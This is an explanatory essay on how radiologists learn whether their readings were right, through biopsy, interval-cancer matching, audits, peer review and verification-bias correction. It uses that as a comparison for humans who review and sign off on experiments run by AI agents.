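# Feedback on errors in radiology and in automated AI research

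## What feedback a reviewer needs, and why radiology is the comparison

Radiologists are physicians who interpret medical images such as X-rays, mammograms, and CT and MRI scans. They write and sign a report on each examination for the doctor who ordered it. Some researchers now do a similar job on the output of AI agents, which are language-model systems that plan a task and carry it out with tools such as databases and program code. In an agent-run experiment, agents write the code, run the tests and draft the conclusions. The reviewer reads the result and records a decision, called the sign-off, on whether others may rely on it. Whoever signs off is responsible for the result.

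Suppose the radiologist has signed a report that misses a small tumour, and the researcher has signed off on a finding that comes from a bug in the code. A biopsy, a later scan or a colleague's audit may expose the missed tumour, sometimes long afterwards. The researcher may not learn of the error until somebody tries to build on the finding and fails, and a bug that raises no error message may never be discovered. A signature can also carry legal liability, but liability does not reveal that an error happened.

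Radiology is the standard comparison partly because of a failed forecast. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and later a Nobel laureate, predicted that computers would replace radiologists within five years. Knowable Magazine reported in 2026 that the profession is growing instead, and that radiology accounts for about three-quarters of the 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared. Few professions have had as much practice at signing off on work done partly by a machine. According to the article, the radiologist has to evaluate each AI decision, nearly all of them correct, and find the rare one that is wrong, which could also describe a reviewer's job. Unaided humans make mistakes too. The article gives an average human error rate of 3 to 5% in diagnostic imaging, or about 40 million errors a year worldwide.

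Research is moving towards the same arrangement. In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, the computational biologist Natasha Latysheva expects scientists to start the day by reviewing experiments that their agents ran overnight. The essay argues that agents have made ideas easy to produce, while testing them remains slow and costly, with mathematics and computer science the main exceptions. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, raises a difficulty that a radiologist reading a scan does not have. Science's existing checks assume human contributors whom others can question and sanction, and agents break that assumption.

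People usually bring up radiology to reassure others that if a physician can responsibly sign for a reading that a machine helped produce, a scientist can sign for an experiment that a machine ran. The argument holds only if both are good at catching errors and know roughly how good they are. Whether they can develop that skill and judge it accurately depends on the feedback they get after signing.

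### Accuracy and calibration

Ground truth is the best available independent answer to whether a judgment was correct, such as a tissue diagnosis or a sound replication (a fresh attempt to obtain the same result). It can still be wrong, because a pathologist can misread a slide and a replication can have a bug. A person receives outcome feedback when they learn whether their own judgment was correct. Ground truth can exist without outcome feedback, as when a hospital holds a biopsy result that the radiologist never sees.

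Four quantities describe a reviewer's performance against ground truth. Sensitivity is the share of real problems, whether cancers or faulty results, that the reviewer catches. Specificity is the share of sound cases that the reviewer passes. The base rate is the share of all cases that have problems. Calibration is how closely a reviewer's stated confidence matches how often they are right. When a calibrated reviewer makes claims with 90% confidence, about 90% of them are right.

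A reviewer can be accurate without being calibrated, or the reverse. Suppose two reviewers, Ann and Bob, judge the same 100 experimental results, 10 of which are faulty. Ann passes every result and says each time that she is 90% sure. Bob reads closely and says each time that he is 99% sure.

| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty results caught, of 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Sound results passed, of 90 | 90 | 86 |
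| Correct judgments, of 100 | 90 | 94 |
| Stated confidence | 90% | 99% |

Ann is perfectly calibrated, but her sensitivity is zero, so she is useless as a safeguard. Bob is a much better reviewer, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of about 96%, but he expects to make one mistake in a hundred and makes six. If a laboratory chose which results to rerun by asking reviewers how sure they were, it would skip Bob's, including the two faulty ones he passed.

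Bob's error is the common one. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes experiments from 1977 in which Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found people 65 to 70% confident when they were right about half the time. In one task, people judged whether a child's drawing came from Europe or Asia. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) proposed that this may happen because people give more weight to considerations that favour their chosen answer than to those against it, either while searching memory or when they later review the evidence and settle on a level of confidence.

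Employers can sometimes detect a problem without checking individual cases. Nina Kottler, a radiologist and chief medical AI officer at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told Knowable Magazine that if radiologists accept an AI tool's result 99 times in 100 when the tool is only 95% accurate, somebody should talk to them. At least four of those acceptances must be mistakes. But the 95% figure can only come from comparing the tool's output with ground truth, so a laboratory that wants to monitor its reviewers this way must first know how often its agents are right.

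### When experience improves judgment

Daniel Kahneman studied how intuitive judgment goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied people whose intuition works, such as fire commanders. They set out to map their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) names two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must have high validity, meaning stable relationships between cues a person could identify and the events that follow. The person must also have adequate opportunity to learn those relationships through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Nurses in neonatal intensive care can detect a dangerous infection before the blood test turns positive, because the infection produces early signs and the nurses have seen many sick infants. Stock pickers do not develop a comparable skill, because public information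 contains almost no reliable cues for them to learn.

Kahneman and Klein place medicine among environments of fairly high validity, which is a point in radiology's favour. They also warn that professionals can be expert at some of their tasks and not at others. A 1992 review by James Shanteau listed physicians both among the professions with genuine expertise and among those without it, depending on the task. Similarly, an auditor who is skilled with accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A reviewer of experiments could easily be quick to see a wrong statistical test but poor at noticing that test data had leaked into the training data.

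Such a reviewer might feel equally sure about both. Kahneman and Klein conclude that subjective confidence is an unreliable sign of validity, because it often depends on how consistent the available information is and not on how good it is. Redundant, flimsy evidence therefore produces too much confidence. In agent-run experiments, when the same system writes the code, draws the charts and drafts the conclusion, agreement among the three is weak evidence that any of them is right.

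In *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, the psychologist Robin Hogarth (2002) calls a learning environment "kind" when people receive accurate and timely feedback, and "wicked" when feedback is lacking or misleading. In wicked environments, people can grow confident in responses that are quite wrong. Hogarth's contrasting examples, quoted in *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (Didau, 2015), are a meteorologist, who soon learns whether it rained, and an emergency physician, who sees how patients respond in the first hours but rarely finds out what happened to them afterwards. The physician's treatment also changes the outcome, whereas a forecast doesn't affect the weather.

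In an extreme case, a New York physician in the early twentieth century had a reputation for diagnosing typhoid before symptoms were clear. The physician felt patients' tongues, going from one to the next with unwashed hands, and the predictions came true because the examination spread the disease. The feedback was always prompt and favourable, but it was worthless as a test of the method.

Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, recast the distinction as a comparison between the setting where a person learns and the setting where they apply the lesson. Their running example is a manager who hires by test score. The manager's experience is misleading if low scorers never get the job, so that nobody sees how they would have performed, if those hired receive special mentoring that lifts their performance, or if the pool of applicants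 changes without the manager's knowledge. This last mismatch is a particular hazard for reviewers of AI output, who may spend months learning one model's typical mistakes and then receive work from its successor, which makes different ones.

Missing cases are also central to *Confidence in Judgment* (Einhorn and Hogarth, 1978), which offers an explanation for why experts and non-experts alike remained very sure of themselves even though research at the time found that they judged badly. The paper considers judgments that lead to a choice between actions, with the outcome arriving later. *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Einhorn and Hogarth, 1981) summarises the argument. People act on the cases they accept and see how these turn out, but they usually cannot see how the rejected cases would have turned out, and they seldom look for evidence against themselves. If most cases are good to begin with,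 the accepted ones mostly succeed, whatever the quality of the judgment.

Such a record reveals little about a reviewer's skill, as the earlier example of 100 results, 10 of them faulty, shows. Suppose a reviewer with no skill accepts 50 of them at random. On average 45 will be sound, so if every accepted result later gets a proper test, the reviewer sees a success rate of 90%. The rejected results are on average just as good, but nobody tests them. A skilled reviewer who catches 8 of the 10 faults and also accepts 50 results will have accepted 48 sound ones, a success rate of 96%. That is only three fewer failures than the unskilled reviewer's average, and about one in twenty reviewers choosing at random would do as well by luck.

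Acting on a judgment can further inflate how accurate it appears. Einhorn and Hogarth describe a waiter who believes he can tell which customers will tip generously and gives them better service. If good service raises tips, his prediction comes true whether or not he can tell who tips well. He could test himself by serving some promising customers badly and some unpromising ones well, but this might cost him money. Research teams have the same problem, because they give a result they believe in more staff time and more attempts to make it work.

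Some evidence suggests that a gap in feedback need not ruin judgment when people can fill it sensibly. *Constructivist Coding*, a 2007 article in *Psychological Science*, reported an experiment in which people who learned from selective, biased feedback performed no worse for it. They reconstructed their experience from general knowledge of the task rather than simply storing the outcomes they saw. The task was simple, however, and a reviewer of unfamiliar experiments has much less general knowledge to fill the gap with.

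A warning also probably wouldn't be enough. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* describes a large pre-registered experiment in which participants saw successful firms whose founders had either all dropped out of college or all graduated, and then bet on a new firm. Those who saw the dropouts were 55 percentage points more likely to bet on a company with a dropout founder, even though they acknowledged that the examples were biased.

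Even with complete feedback, a reviewer can keep a wrong idea of how the task works despite a great deal of contrary evidence. Suppose that 15% of results are faulty and that an automatic checker classifies sound and faulty results correctly 80% of the time. Out of 100 results, it flags 12 faulty ones and 17 sound ones, so a flagged result has a 41% chance of being faulty. Someone who ignores the base rate will say 80%. In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2020) gave laboratory subjects feedback on a problem of this type. A majority began by neglecting the base rate, and their learning was still slow and partial after 200 rounds.

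### Five properties of a feedback channel

What a radiologist or reviewer can learn from past judgments depends on how many of those judgments someone checks, how the checked cases are selected, how soon the result comes, how reliable it is, and whether it reaches the person who made the judgment.

The number of checks limits how much a reviewer can learn from feedback. A radiologist who errs in 4% of readings makes 40 mistakes in 1,000 cases. If somebody checks one case in twenty at random, they will find about two of those mistakes, too few to show what kinds of case cause trouble. Speed also matters, because by the time a late answer arrives, the reviewer remembers little of what prompted the judgment and has already passed many more results on the same reasoning.

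Selection distorts feedback through partial verification, where only some judgments, usually not a random sample, are ever checked against ground truth. The errors that stay hidden differ between the two jobs. Radiologists tend to hear more about their false alarms than their missed cancers, because a suspicious scan leads to further tests, while a missed cancer can go unnoticed for some time. Reviewers of experimental results, if they get any feedback, hear more about the faulty results they passed, because those results go into use, where the faults may show up. A sound result that a reviewer wrongly rejects is normally dropped, so the mistake is not discovered.

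Kahneman and Klein call reliable feedback "unequivocal". A failed replication may mean that the original result was false or that whoever repeated the work made a mistake, and a reviewer who can choose between these explanations will be tempted to pick the one that makes their own judgment look right. Reviewers need feedback that is quick as well as reliable, because a quick answer can be unreliable and a reliable one can take years.

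The person who signed must then receive the answer, and its form matters. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt that he knew each one well. The training school sent back statistics showing that the assessments had negligible validity. The feedback was clear and reached the right person, but he remained just as convinced that he understood each new candidate.

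## How radiologists find out whether a reading was right

Breast screening has the most organised feedback in radiology, but even there, how soon radiologists learn whether they were right depends on what they decided. They can usually find out within about five weeks whether a woman they called back after a suspicious mammogram has cancer, but if they wrongly pass a mammogram as normal, they may not find out for two years or more.

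### From a suspicious mammogram to a tissue diagnosis

BreastScreen Australia, the national screening programme, invites women aged 50 to 74 for a free mammogram every two years. Its *National Accreditation Standards* (2023) set targets for how long each later step should take, so a suspicious mammogram can be followed from the first reading to the tissue report.

On day 0 the woman has her mammogram. Two readers, at least one of whom must be a radiologist, examine the images without knowing each other's decision. If both decide that she needs further tests, the service recalls her, but at this point the readers can learn only that a colleague shares their suspicion. At least 90% of women should have their screening result within 14 days, and at least 90% of those who need further tests should attend an assessment clinic within 28 days of the mammogram.

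At the clinic, staff take more detailed mammograms and often an ultrasound scan, and a doctor may examine the breast. Many women are cleared at this visit. The target is for 95% of women who do not need a biopsy to receive a definite recommendation at their first visit, so about four weeks after screening the radiologist can learn that a recall was probably a false alarm, although the evidence is still only more imaging. Most recalls are false alarms. In 2012 Australian services recalled 3.4% of women who came for a repeat screen, and the programme expects services to find at least 35 invasive cancers per 10,000 such women. At those rates, about one recall in ten leads to a diagnosis of invasive cancer.

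If the area still looks suspicious, a doctor samples it with a needle, usually by core biopsy, which removes thin cylinders of tissue. A pathologist examines the sample under a microscope and reports whether it is benign or malignant. This report is the first direct evidence of whether the readers' suspicion was right. At least 85% of women should hear the result within seven days, or by day 35 if they waited the full 28 days for their clinic visit.

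Somebody must still check the result against the images, since a needle can miss its target. In Australia, a radiologist and at least one other doctor review every needle biopsy before the woman hears the outcome, and a radiologist consults a pathologist if the findings do not match. Suppose the mammogram showed a cluster of tiny calcium specks, which can be a sign of early cancer, but the pathologist finds only healthy tissue. If an X-ray of the sample shows no calcium, the needle probably missed, and the woman needs another biopsy or an operation to remove the area. If the sample contains the specks, the benign result is much more believable.

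Surgery provides a further check, because a pathologist can then examine the whole lesion. Sometimes the surgical specimen contains no cancer even though the biopsy showed it. BreastScreen Australia lists several explanations that are more common than a mistake by the first pathologist. The needle may have removed the entire tumour, the surgeon may have missed it, or drug treatment before the operation may have destroyed it, as happens in 10 to 15% of cancers treated with chemotherapy first. To find out which happened, doctors re-examine the original slides and compare images from before and after surgery. The programme estimates that such mistakes occur in about 2 in 100,000 biopsies.

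How much of this the original reader learns depends on how the service divides its work, because the radiologist at the clinic may not be the one who read the screening mammogram. BreastScreen Australia considers it desirable for radiologists to do both jobs. Tavakoli Taba, Hossain and colleagues interviewed 17 radiologists for *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists* (2017). One said that working at the clinic is instructive because a lesion that resembles normal breast tissue sometimes turns out to be cancer. The interviewees also learned from meetings at which pathologists showed them the slides and explained why a lesion had looked as it did on the scan. Some practices hold these meetings weekly and others monthly. Attendance is voluntary, and some radiologists don't have time to go.

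### Findings that are probably benign

Radiologists in the United States classify mammograms with BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's standard categories. Category 3 means "probably benign", with no more than a 2% chance of cancer. The usual plan is to repeat the imaging after 6, 12 and 24 months instead of doing a biopsy, on the reasoning that a cancer will probably change in that time and a harmless lump will not.

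Because the category has a probability attached, researchers can test whether radiologists who use it are calibrated. *6-month follow-up effective for BI-RADS 3 mammo findings* (2020), a news report from AuntMinnie, describes a study in which the radiologist Wendie Berg and colleagues examined the records of 43,628 women at 471 US facilities. All had a category 3 finding after a screening mammogram. Doctors eventually diagnosed cancer in 810 of them, or 1.86%, so the radiologists as a group were just inside the 2% limit.

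Doctors made 57.8% of the cancer diagnoses at or before the six-month visit. Of the women who had imaging at six months, 45.7% had their finding downgraded to benign or normal. The others waited longer for a clear answer. Only 11% of women ever had a biopsy. For the rest, the evidence was that the finding had stayed the same or disappeared.

The study also included only women who came back for imaging, which excluded almost half of the category 3 cases in the national database. Only 6% of the women included completed all three recommended visits. If the women who stayed away had cancer more or less often than those who returned, 1.86% is the wrong figure for the category as a whole.

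Good calibration across 471 facilities does not guarantee that any one radiologist is well calibrated. If one radiologist puts too many worrying lesions in category 3 and another uses it for obviously harmless ones, their combined cancer rate can still look right. A radiologist who assigns the category 100 times should expect about two cancers, which is too few to show whether they are making either mistake. They may not hear about those two, because whoever is on duty six months later reads the follow-up images.

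### Cancers that appear after a normal result

An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a negative screening examination and before the next one is due. Often the woman has noticed a lump and gone to her own doctor, so the screening service may not know about the cancer. BreastScreen Australia finds these cases by matching its screening records against state and territory cancer registries, the official records of cancer diagnoses. The service therefore learns of a cancer only after it is diagnosed, which can take nearly two years, and after the registry supplies its data.

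A match does not prove that the reader made a mistake, so a senior radiologist reviews the screening images, alongside any available later diagnostic images, and decides whether the cancer was visible at screening. If it was, the case counts as a failure of screening. If it was not, because the tumour grew quickly or dense tissue hid it, the case is a "true interval" cancer. BreastScreen Australia cites figures for 2009–2010 in which more than 80% of interval cancers in the Australian programme were true intervals. The classification is a judgment, and an awkward one to make because the reviewing radiologist knows that there is a cancer to find.

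The feedback is sparse as well as slow. The programme's limits are 7.5 interval cancers per 10,000 women in the first year after a normal result and 15 per 10,000 in the second. At those limits, a radiologist who reads 2,000 screens a year, the programme's minimum, would eventually hear of four or five interval cancers from each year's work. If 80% are true intervals, about one will be a cancer the radiologist could have seen.

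Registry matching also leaves out slow-growing cancers that cause no symptoms. If one reader overlooks such a cancer and another catches it at the next screen two years later, it counts as a success for the second screen, not as an interval cancer. The miss is found only if someone reviews the earlier images.

### Second readings and the US audit

Two independent readings can expose a mistake much sooner. When Australian readers disagree, either a third reader decides or the original two discuss the case until they agree. The original two can learn within days that they disagreed, but not necessarily who was right. If the woman is recalled, further tests will show which of them was right. If she isn't, the reader who was suspicious gets no answer unless a cancer is found later.

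The readers may also agree and both be wrong. According to the UK government's *Arbitration guidance*, a third reader who settles disagreements can reduce unnecessary recalls but cannot increase the sensitivity of the readings. If both readers miss a cancer, there is no disagreement to settle, so the third reader never sees the case.

The most useful feedback from double reading comes from invasive cancers that one reader missed and the other caught, which the programme calls "one reader misses". The second reader's suspicion leads to a biopsy, which shows that the first reader was wrong. Without the second reader, the cancer might have gone unnoticed until it caused symptoms.

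In the United States a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram, and federal law requires an audit of outcomes. Under the rules that implement the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992, each facility must follow up its positive mammograms, try to obtain the pathology results and compare them with what the radiologist reported. It must analyse the data at least once a year, for each radiologist and for the facility as a whole, and give radiologists their own results. Since September 2024 the rules have specified three measures:

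- The recall rate is the percentage of screening mammograms after which the radiologist asks for more imaging.
- The cancer detection rate is the number of cancers found per 1,000 women screened.
- The positive predictive value is the percentage of positive mammograms followed by a cancer diagnosis within a year.

A radiologist who reads 1,000 screening mammograms, recalls 100 women and finds five cancers has a recall rate of 10%, a detection rate of 5 per 1,000 and a positive predictive value of 5%. Those figures would be the same whether the radiologist missed one cancer or five. The rules do not require facilities to measure sensitivity, because calculating it means finding the missed cancers. A facility that learns of a cancer in one of its patients must review her earlier mammograms, but it does not have to search a registry for such cases.

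### What BreastScreen Australia sends to its readers

BreastScreen Australia combines most of these sources of feedback, and the feedback begins before a radiologist works independently. Radiologists told Tavakoli Taba and colleagues that new readers must complete 2,000 "shadow" readings. The new reader reads the same women's mammograms as a qualified reader, and a senior radiologist then goes over the results with them, including missed cancers and incorrect recalls. The programme's written standards instead let the supervisor set the number, typically 500 to 2,000 depending on experience, and require a satisfactory audit before independent reading starts.

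Qualified readers then get feedback on two timescales. The interviewees said that they receive a list of all biopsy results every month and can scroll through the recalled cases to see what the pathologist found. They can therefore learn from cases whose images they may still remember fairly well. The national standards do not mention a monthly list, so practice may vary between services.

Every three months each reader also receives a personal report. It covers their recall rate, the cancers they detected (with small ones counted separately), and the cancers they missed but the other reader caught. The radiologist responsible for the quality of the service's screen reading also sees the report and must discuss it with the reader. Readers hear about interval cancers too, especially those in women whose mammograms they read. One interviewee said the compulsory audit was a reason they liked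 the work.

A quarterly report covers few cancers. Someone who reads 2,000 repeat screens a year reads about 500 in a quarter, and should find about two invasive cancers among them to meet the programme's minimum detection rate. Missing one could halve the reader's detection rate for that quarter. The reports therefore include totals for the previous 12 and 24 months, and services use statistical limits to decide whether a low rate could be due to chance.

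These limits have to be generous. BreastScreen Australia gives the example of a reader who finds five invasive cancers in 2,000 first-time screens, or 25 per 10,000. The standard is 50 per 10,000, but the lower limit for that number of screens is 24, so the reader passes with half the expected rate. The low rate may be due to bad luck or a real weakness, and nobody can tell which from these figures. Services can also ask readers to take a test on images with known diagnoses, which gives results immediately.

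The programme is under review. The Department of Health and Aged Care's *BreastScreen Australia Review Workstream 2 Quality and Safety Review Final Report* (2026), which relies largely on the opinions of staff and other stakeholders, concluded that accreditation had done little for continuous improvement. It recommended a national system for real-time monitoring and performance feedback.

### When a colleague disagrees

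Most radiology is not breast screening, and most radiologists have no registry or biopsy list to check their readings against. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* (O'Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski, 2013) describes comparison with the patient's eventual diagnosis as the definitive way to assess quality, but says that doing this for all of radiology would cost too much, because diagnoses can take a long time to become clear and somebody has to collect them. The accepted substitute is agreement between radiologists.

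In North America the main system for measuring agreement has been RADPEER, run by the American College of Radiology. It makes use of the fact that radiologists often look at a patient's earlier scans when they read a new one. While doing so, the radiologist also scores the earlier report. In the version that O'Keeffe and colleagues used, the scores were:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Praise for the original reading |
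| 1 | Agreement |
| 2 | An error in a diagnosis that radiologists would not usually make |
| 3 | An error in a diagnosis that they should usually make |
| 4 | An error in a diagnosis that they should almost always make |

When review of a reading depends on the patient's next scan, it may come days or years later. If the patient never returns, the reading gets no such review.

RADPEER was meant to cover every case with an earlier scan, but busy radiologists skip some, probably the complicated ones most often. O'Keeffe and colleagues tried to solve this at a Canadian practice with software that picked cases at random and presented them for review during normal work. Ten reviewers completed 1,705 of 2,241 assigned reviews, with individual completion rates ranging from 26% to 100%. The reviewers agreed with the original report in 99.1% of cases and recorded 12 errors or differences of opinion,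 ten of which they considered clinically significant.

Such a high rate of agreement is hard to interpret. The reviewers found no errors in 385 mammograms, but that many ordinary screening mammograms would typically include only one or two cancers. The scores also depend on who gives them. In an earlier study that O'Keeffe and colleagues cite, the share of cases given a score of 2 varied from 0 to 7.3% among radiologists at one institution. Another study found that reviewers wrote criticisms of reports they still scored as 1.

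Even an honest and careful colleague cannot establish whether a reading was right just by rereading the scan. Suppose a radiologist misses 20 cancers, and a colleague who rereads the scans spots 12 of them. Peer review will count the other eight as agreements, although both radiologists missed them. When the colleague disagrees, the original reader may still have been right. A later scan can help settle the matter, for example by showing that a faint spot has grown, but it also makes the spot seem more obvious on the earlier scan than it was at the time.

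Many departments have moved from scoring to peer learning, in which radiologists share instructive mistakes and good catches. Nobody grades the original reader, which removes one reason to be lenient or to avoid raising a problem. Accrediting and certifying bodies now accept peer learning in place of scoring. The change fits the evidence that scores are inconsistent and nearly all the same, and discussing how somebody overlooked a fracture is more useful to a colleague than a score. But because participants choose the cases, a department can collect 50 good examples of missed fractures without learning how often its radiologists miss them.

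### Matching pathology to scans outside breast imaging

Tissue results often exist for other parts of the body too, but they go to the surgeon or oncologist, not the radiologist. A radiologist who reports a suspicious mass in the liver may intend to look up the biopsy and never find the time. Kelahan, Kalaria and Filice (2016), in *Keeping Abreast of Breast Imagers*, point out that breast radiologists are expected to compare pathology with imaging, while radiologists in other specialties have no explicit duty to do so. They built a tool at MedStar Georgetown University Hospital in Washington to look up the pathology results for radiologists.

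Each night the software collected new pathology results for patients who had undergone imaging in the previous 60 days. It then labelled the pathology and radiology reports with anatomical terms from RadLex, a standard vocabulary for radiology. If either of the two most frequent terms in the pathology report also appeared in the radiology report, the software treated the two reports as a match. The radiologist could open the pair on a web page and mark the pathology result as expected, unexpected or irrelevant to the scan.

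Matching by keyword caused some errors. The software linked a bowel biopsy to an ultrasound scan of the leg because the patient's history mentioned a small-bowel transplant. It also failed to connect fluid samples from around the lungs with chest scans, because RadLex contained "pleura" but not "pleural". After the team excluded plain X-rays and leg ultrasounds, the tool found 60% of the relevant matches and rejected 93% of the irrelevant ones. If a radiologist overlooks a tumour in January and the patient doesn't have a biopsy until the summer, the 60-day limit prevents the software from connecting the biopsy to the January scan.

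Ahmed, Barish and colleagues, in *RadPath*, describe a larger system at Northwell Health, a New York hospital network that performs over 2.5 million imaging studies a year. The system gathers pathology reports from more than 20 facilities, finds the relevant earlier scans and emails each radiologist once a week. The radiologist can read the radiology and pathology reports side by side and open the images. According to the abstract, 162 users had reviewed 17,518 cases by March 2025, although its conclusion puts the number of cases at over 6,400.

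Users marked 214 cases as discordant, or 1.2% of the larger total. This is not a reliable measure of Northwell's error rate, because the radiologists chose which cases to open and judged for themselves whether the pathology contradicted their reports. If a report listed four possible diagnoses and the third was correct, one radiologist might count it as a success and another as a miss. The system does show tissue diagnoses to the radiologists who read the scans, usually without anyone having to search for them, but only for patients who had tissue taken.

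### The channels compared

The ratings below assume that each channel works as intended. Delay runs from the original reading.

| Channel | Delay | Coverage | Selection | Reliability | Does the result reach the reader? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy after recall | About 5 weeks | The minority of women who need a biopsy | Suspicious readings only | High, if imaging and tissue agree | Yes, through clinics, meetings or result lists |
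| Follow-up of probably benign findings | 6 to 24 months | Women who return | Loses those who drop out | Moderate; usually further imaging, not tissue | Not automatically |
| Interval-cancer matching | Up to 2 years, plus registry time | Normal screening results | Omits misses that cause no symptoms before the next screen | High for the cancer, lower for whether it was visible | Yes, in BreastScreen Australia |
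| Second reading | Days for a disagreement; up to several months for a confirmed miss | Every screen in Australia | Omits cancers that both readers miss | Low alone, high if a biopsy follows | Yes, in quarterly reports |
| US mammography audit | Often a year or more | Mainly positive mammograms | Few missed cancers | High for biopsied cases; small numbers per reader | Yes, at least yearly |
| RADPEER scoring | Until the next scan | A sample of patients who return | Reviewers may skip hard cases | Low to moderate; a colleague's opinion | Usually |
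| Peer learning | Days to years | Cases that colleagues submit | Favours instructive cases | Moderate; better with a known diagnosis | Yes |
| Automated pathology matching | Days to about 2 months | Patients who have tissue taken | Omits untested patients and late diagnoses | High for tissue, lower for the match | Yes, if the reader opens it |

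## Where radiology's feedback fails, and whether it improves readers

A biopsy is the best evidence radiology has about whether a reading was right, but most readings don't lead to one. Doctors take tissue mainly after suspicious readings, and this partial verification distorts radiologists' statistics and may also distort their habits.

### Estimating the misses that nobody checked

Suppose a radiologist reads 1,000 scans and calls 100 of them positive. All 100 patients have a biopsy, and 40 turn out to have cancer. The hospital also randomly picks 90 of the 900 patients with negative readings, investigates them thoroughly and finds one cancer.

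| | Positive readings | Negative readings |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 100 | 900 |
| Patients checked | 100 | 90 |
| Cancers among those checked | 40 | 1 |
| Estimated cancers among all | 40 | 10 |

An auditor who counts only the 190 patients with a known answer will find 41 cancers, 40 of which the radiologist caught, and will report a sensitivity of 40/41, or 98%. But the hospital checked only 90 of the 900 patients with negative readings, and one of those 90 had cancer. If the rate is the same among the unchecked patients, the radiologist missed about ten cancers and caught 40 out of 50, a sensitivity of about 80%.

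Specificity, by contrast, comes out too low. Among checked patients without cancer, the radiologist correctly read 89 of 149 as negative, or 60%. Scaling up the negative readings gives 890 of 950, or 94%. The auditor would conclude that the radiologist misses almost no cancers and often raises false alarms, when the radiologist actually misses a fifth of the cancers and seldom raises a false alarm.

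Statisticians call this distortion verification bias, and the scaling-up is the Begg–Greenes correction, named after the two researchers who proposed it. In general form:

corrected sensitivity = (n₁ × p₁) ÷ (n₁ × p₁ + n₂ × p₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of positive and negative readings, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares of checked patients in each group who have cancer. In the example, n₁ × p₁ is 100 × 40/100 = 40 and n₂ × p₂ is 900 × 1/90 = 10. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* applied the correction to real data from a needle test for breast cancer, which lowered the test's estimated sensitivity from 97% to 86%.

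The correction assumes that, among patients with the same reading, those with cancer are as likely to be checked as those without. Choosing the 90 patients at random guarantees this in the example, but hospitals rarely choose at random. Suppose instead that the 90 came back because they felt unwell, and that they include eight of the ten missed cancers. The formula will then estimate 80 missed cancers and a sensitivity of 33%. If the 90 are healthy people who came back for a routine scan, and none has cancer, the formula will estimate a sensitivity of 100%. The true sensitivity is 80% in both cases. Statisticians can adjust for the reasons behind a check, such as symptoms, but only if someone recorded them.

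Even with a random sample, the estimate depends heavily on chance. If ten of the 900 patients have cancer, a random 90 will include none of them about 35% of the time, and the radiologist will appear to have missed no cancers. Two cancers in the sample would lower the corrected sensitivity to 67%. The single cancer in the example is consistent with a cancer rate among negative readings of anywhere from 0.03% to 6%, and therefore with a sensitivity anywhere from 42% to 99%.

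Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, tested how serious this problem is for screening. They simulated studies of 5,000 people in which doctors verified the result for 10%, mostly those with high test scores. After correction, such a study measured the test's overall accuracy about as precisely as a study of 100 people with every result verified. They also re-examined a published study of cervical screening that had reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. The investigators had found no missed cases, and finding just one would have lowered the estimate to 70%. The estimate from a heart-imaging study with 32 known misses was more stable, and finding 25 or 40 misses instead would have moved it only to 68% or 62%. A reliable estimate of sensitivity therefore requires a fair number of known misses, and a hospital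 with a good radiologist has to check a great many scans read as normal to find them.

The radiologist in the example doesn't have a corrected estimate to learn from. They hear about all 60 of their false alarms but only one of the ten cancers they missed. In response, they might well call fewer scans positive. This would spare some patients a biopsy, but it could also add to the nine missed cancers that the radiologist doesn't know about.

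### Tissue results that go unread or turn out to be wrong

Outside breast imaging, radiologists often never see their patients' pathology results unless an automated tool sends them. The trade publication Radiology Business reported on a test of such a tool by Ankur Doshi and colleagues at New York University. Five specialists in abdominal imaging reviewed the pathology results for their own ultrasound, CT and MRI examinations from August 2017 to June 2018, and marked 234 as discordant with their reports. For more than 70% of these, they said they would not have followed up without the tool. In just over 4% of the discordant cases, the radiologist had to do something further, such as speak to the pathologist or the patient's doctor.

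The radiologists looked at the images again after more than 93% of the discordant results, and they called 88% of them a learning opportunity. But they thought only 39% would definitely or probably affect their later readings, and they were unsure about another 31%. These are the radiologists' own impressions, and the study did not measure whether they became more accurate.

A discordant result can also mean that the radiologist was right and the biopsy was wrong. *Improving Patient Care through Radiology-Pathology Concordance Review* (2022), a study from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, covers biopsies of areas that had looked malignant on a scan but where the pathologist found only benign tissue or could not make a diagnosis. It reports that 104 of 926 cases (11%) were discordant, and that 59 of those 104 patients (57%) proved to have cancer. When radiologists considered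 the pathology report alongside the images and recommended another biopsy, more patients had one. Repeat biopsy or surgery led to a definite diagnosis sooner than repeat imaging did.

If the hospital had sent those first pathology reports to the radiologists as outcome feedback, they would have been told in 59 cases that a correct suspicion was probably a false alarm. A radiologist who learned from this feedback would have become less suspicious of the kind of shadow that was cancer.

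The problem also occurs in breast imaging, though less often. Yincharoen, Sharma and Tawanwongsri (2026), in *Radiologic–Pathologic Discordance After Image-Guided Breast Biopsy*, reviewed 23 studies. In those that covered all biopsies at a centre, 1.2 to 5.3% of biopsies were discordant, meaning that they gave a benign result that did not explain the suspicious image. Further tissue commonly showed cancer in 20 to 40% of discordant cases, although the range across all the studies was 0 to 100% because some included only highly selected patients. If 3% of biopsies are discordant and 30% of those cases are cancer, about nine biopsies in 1,000 have missed a cancer. The needle may have missed the lesion or sampled only a benign part of it, or the pathologist may have misread the sample.

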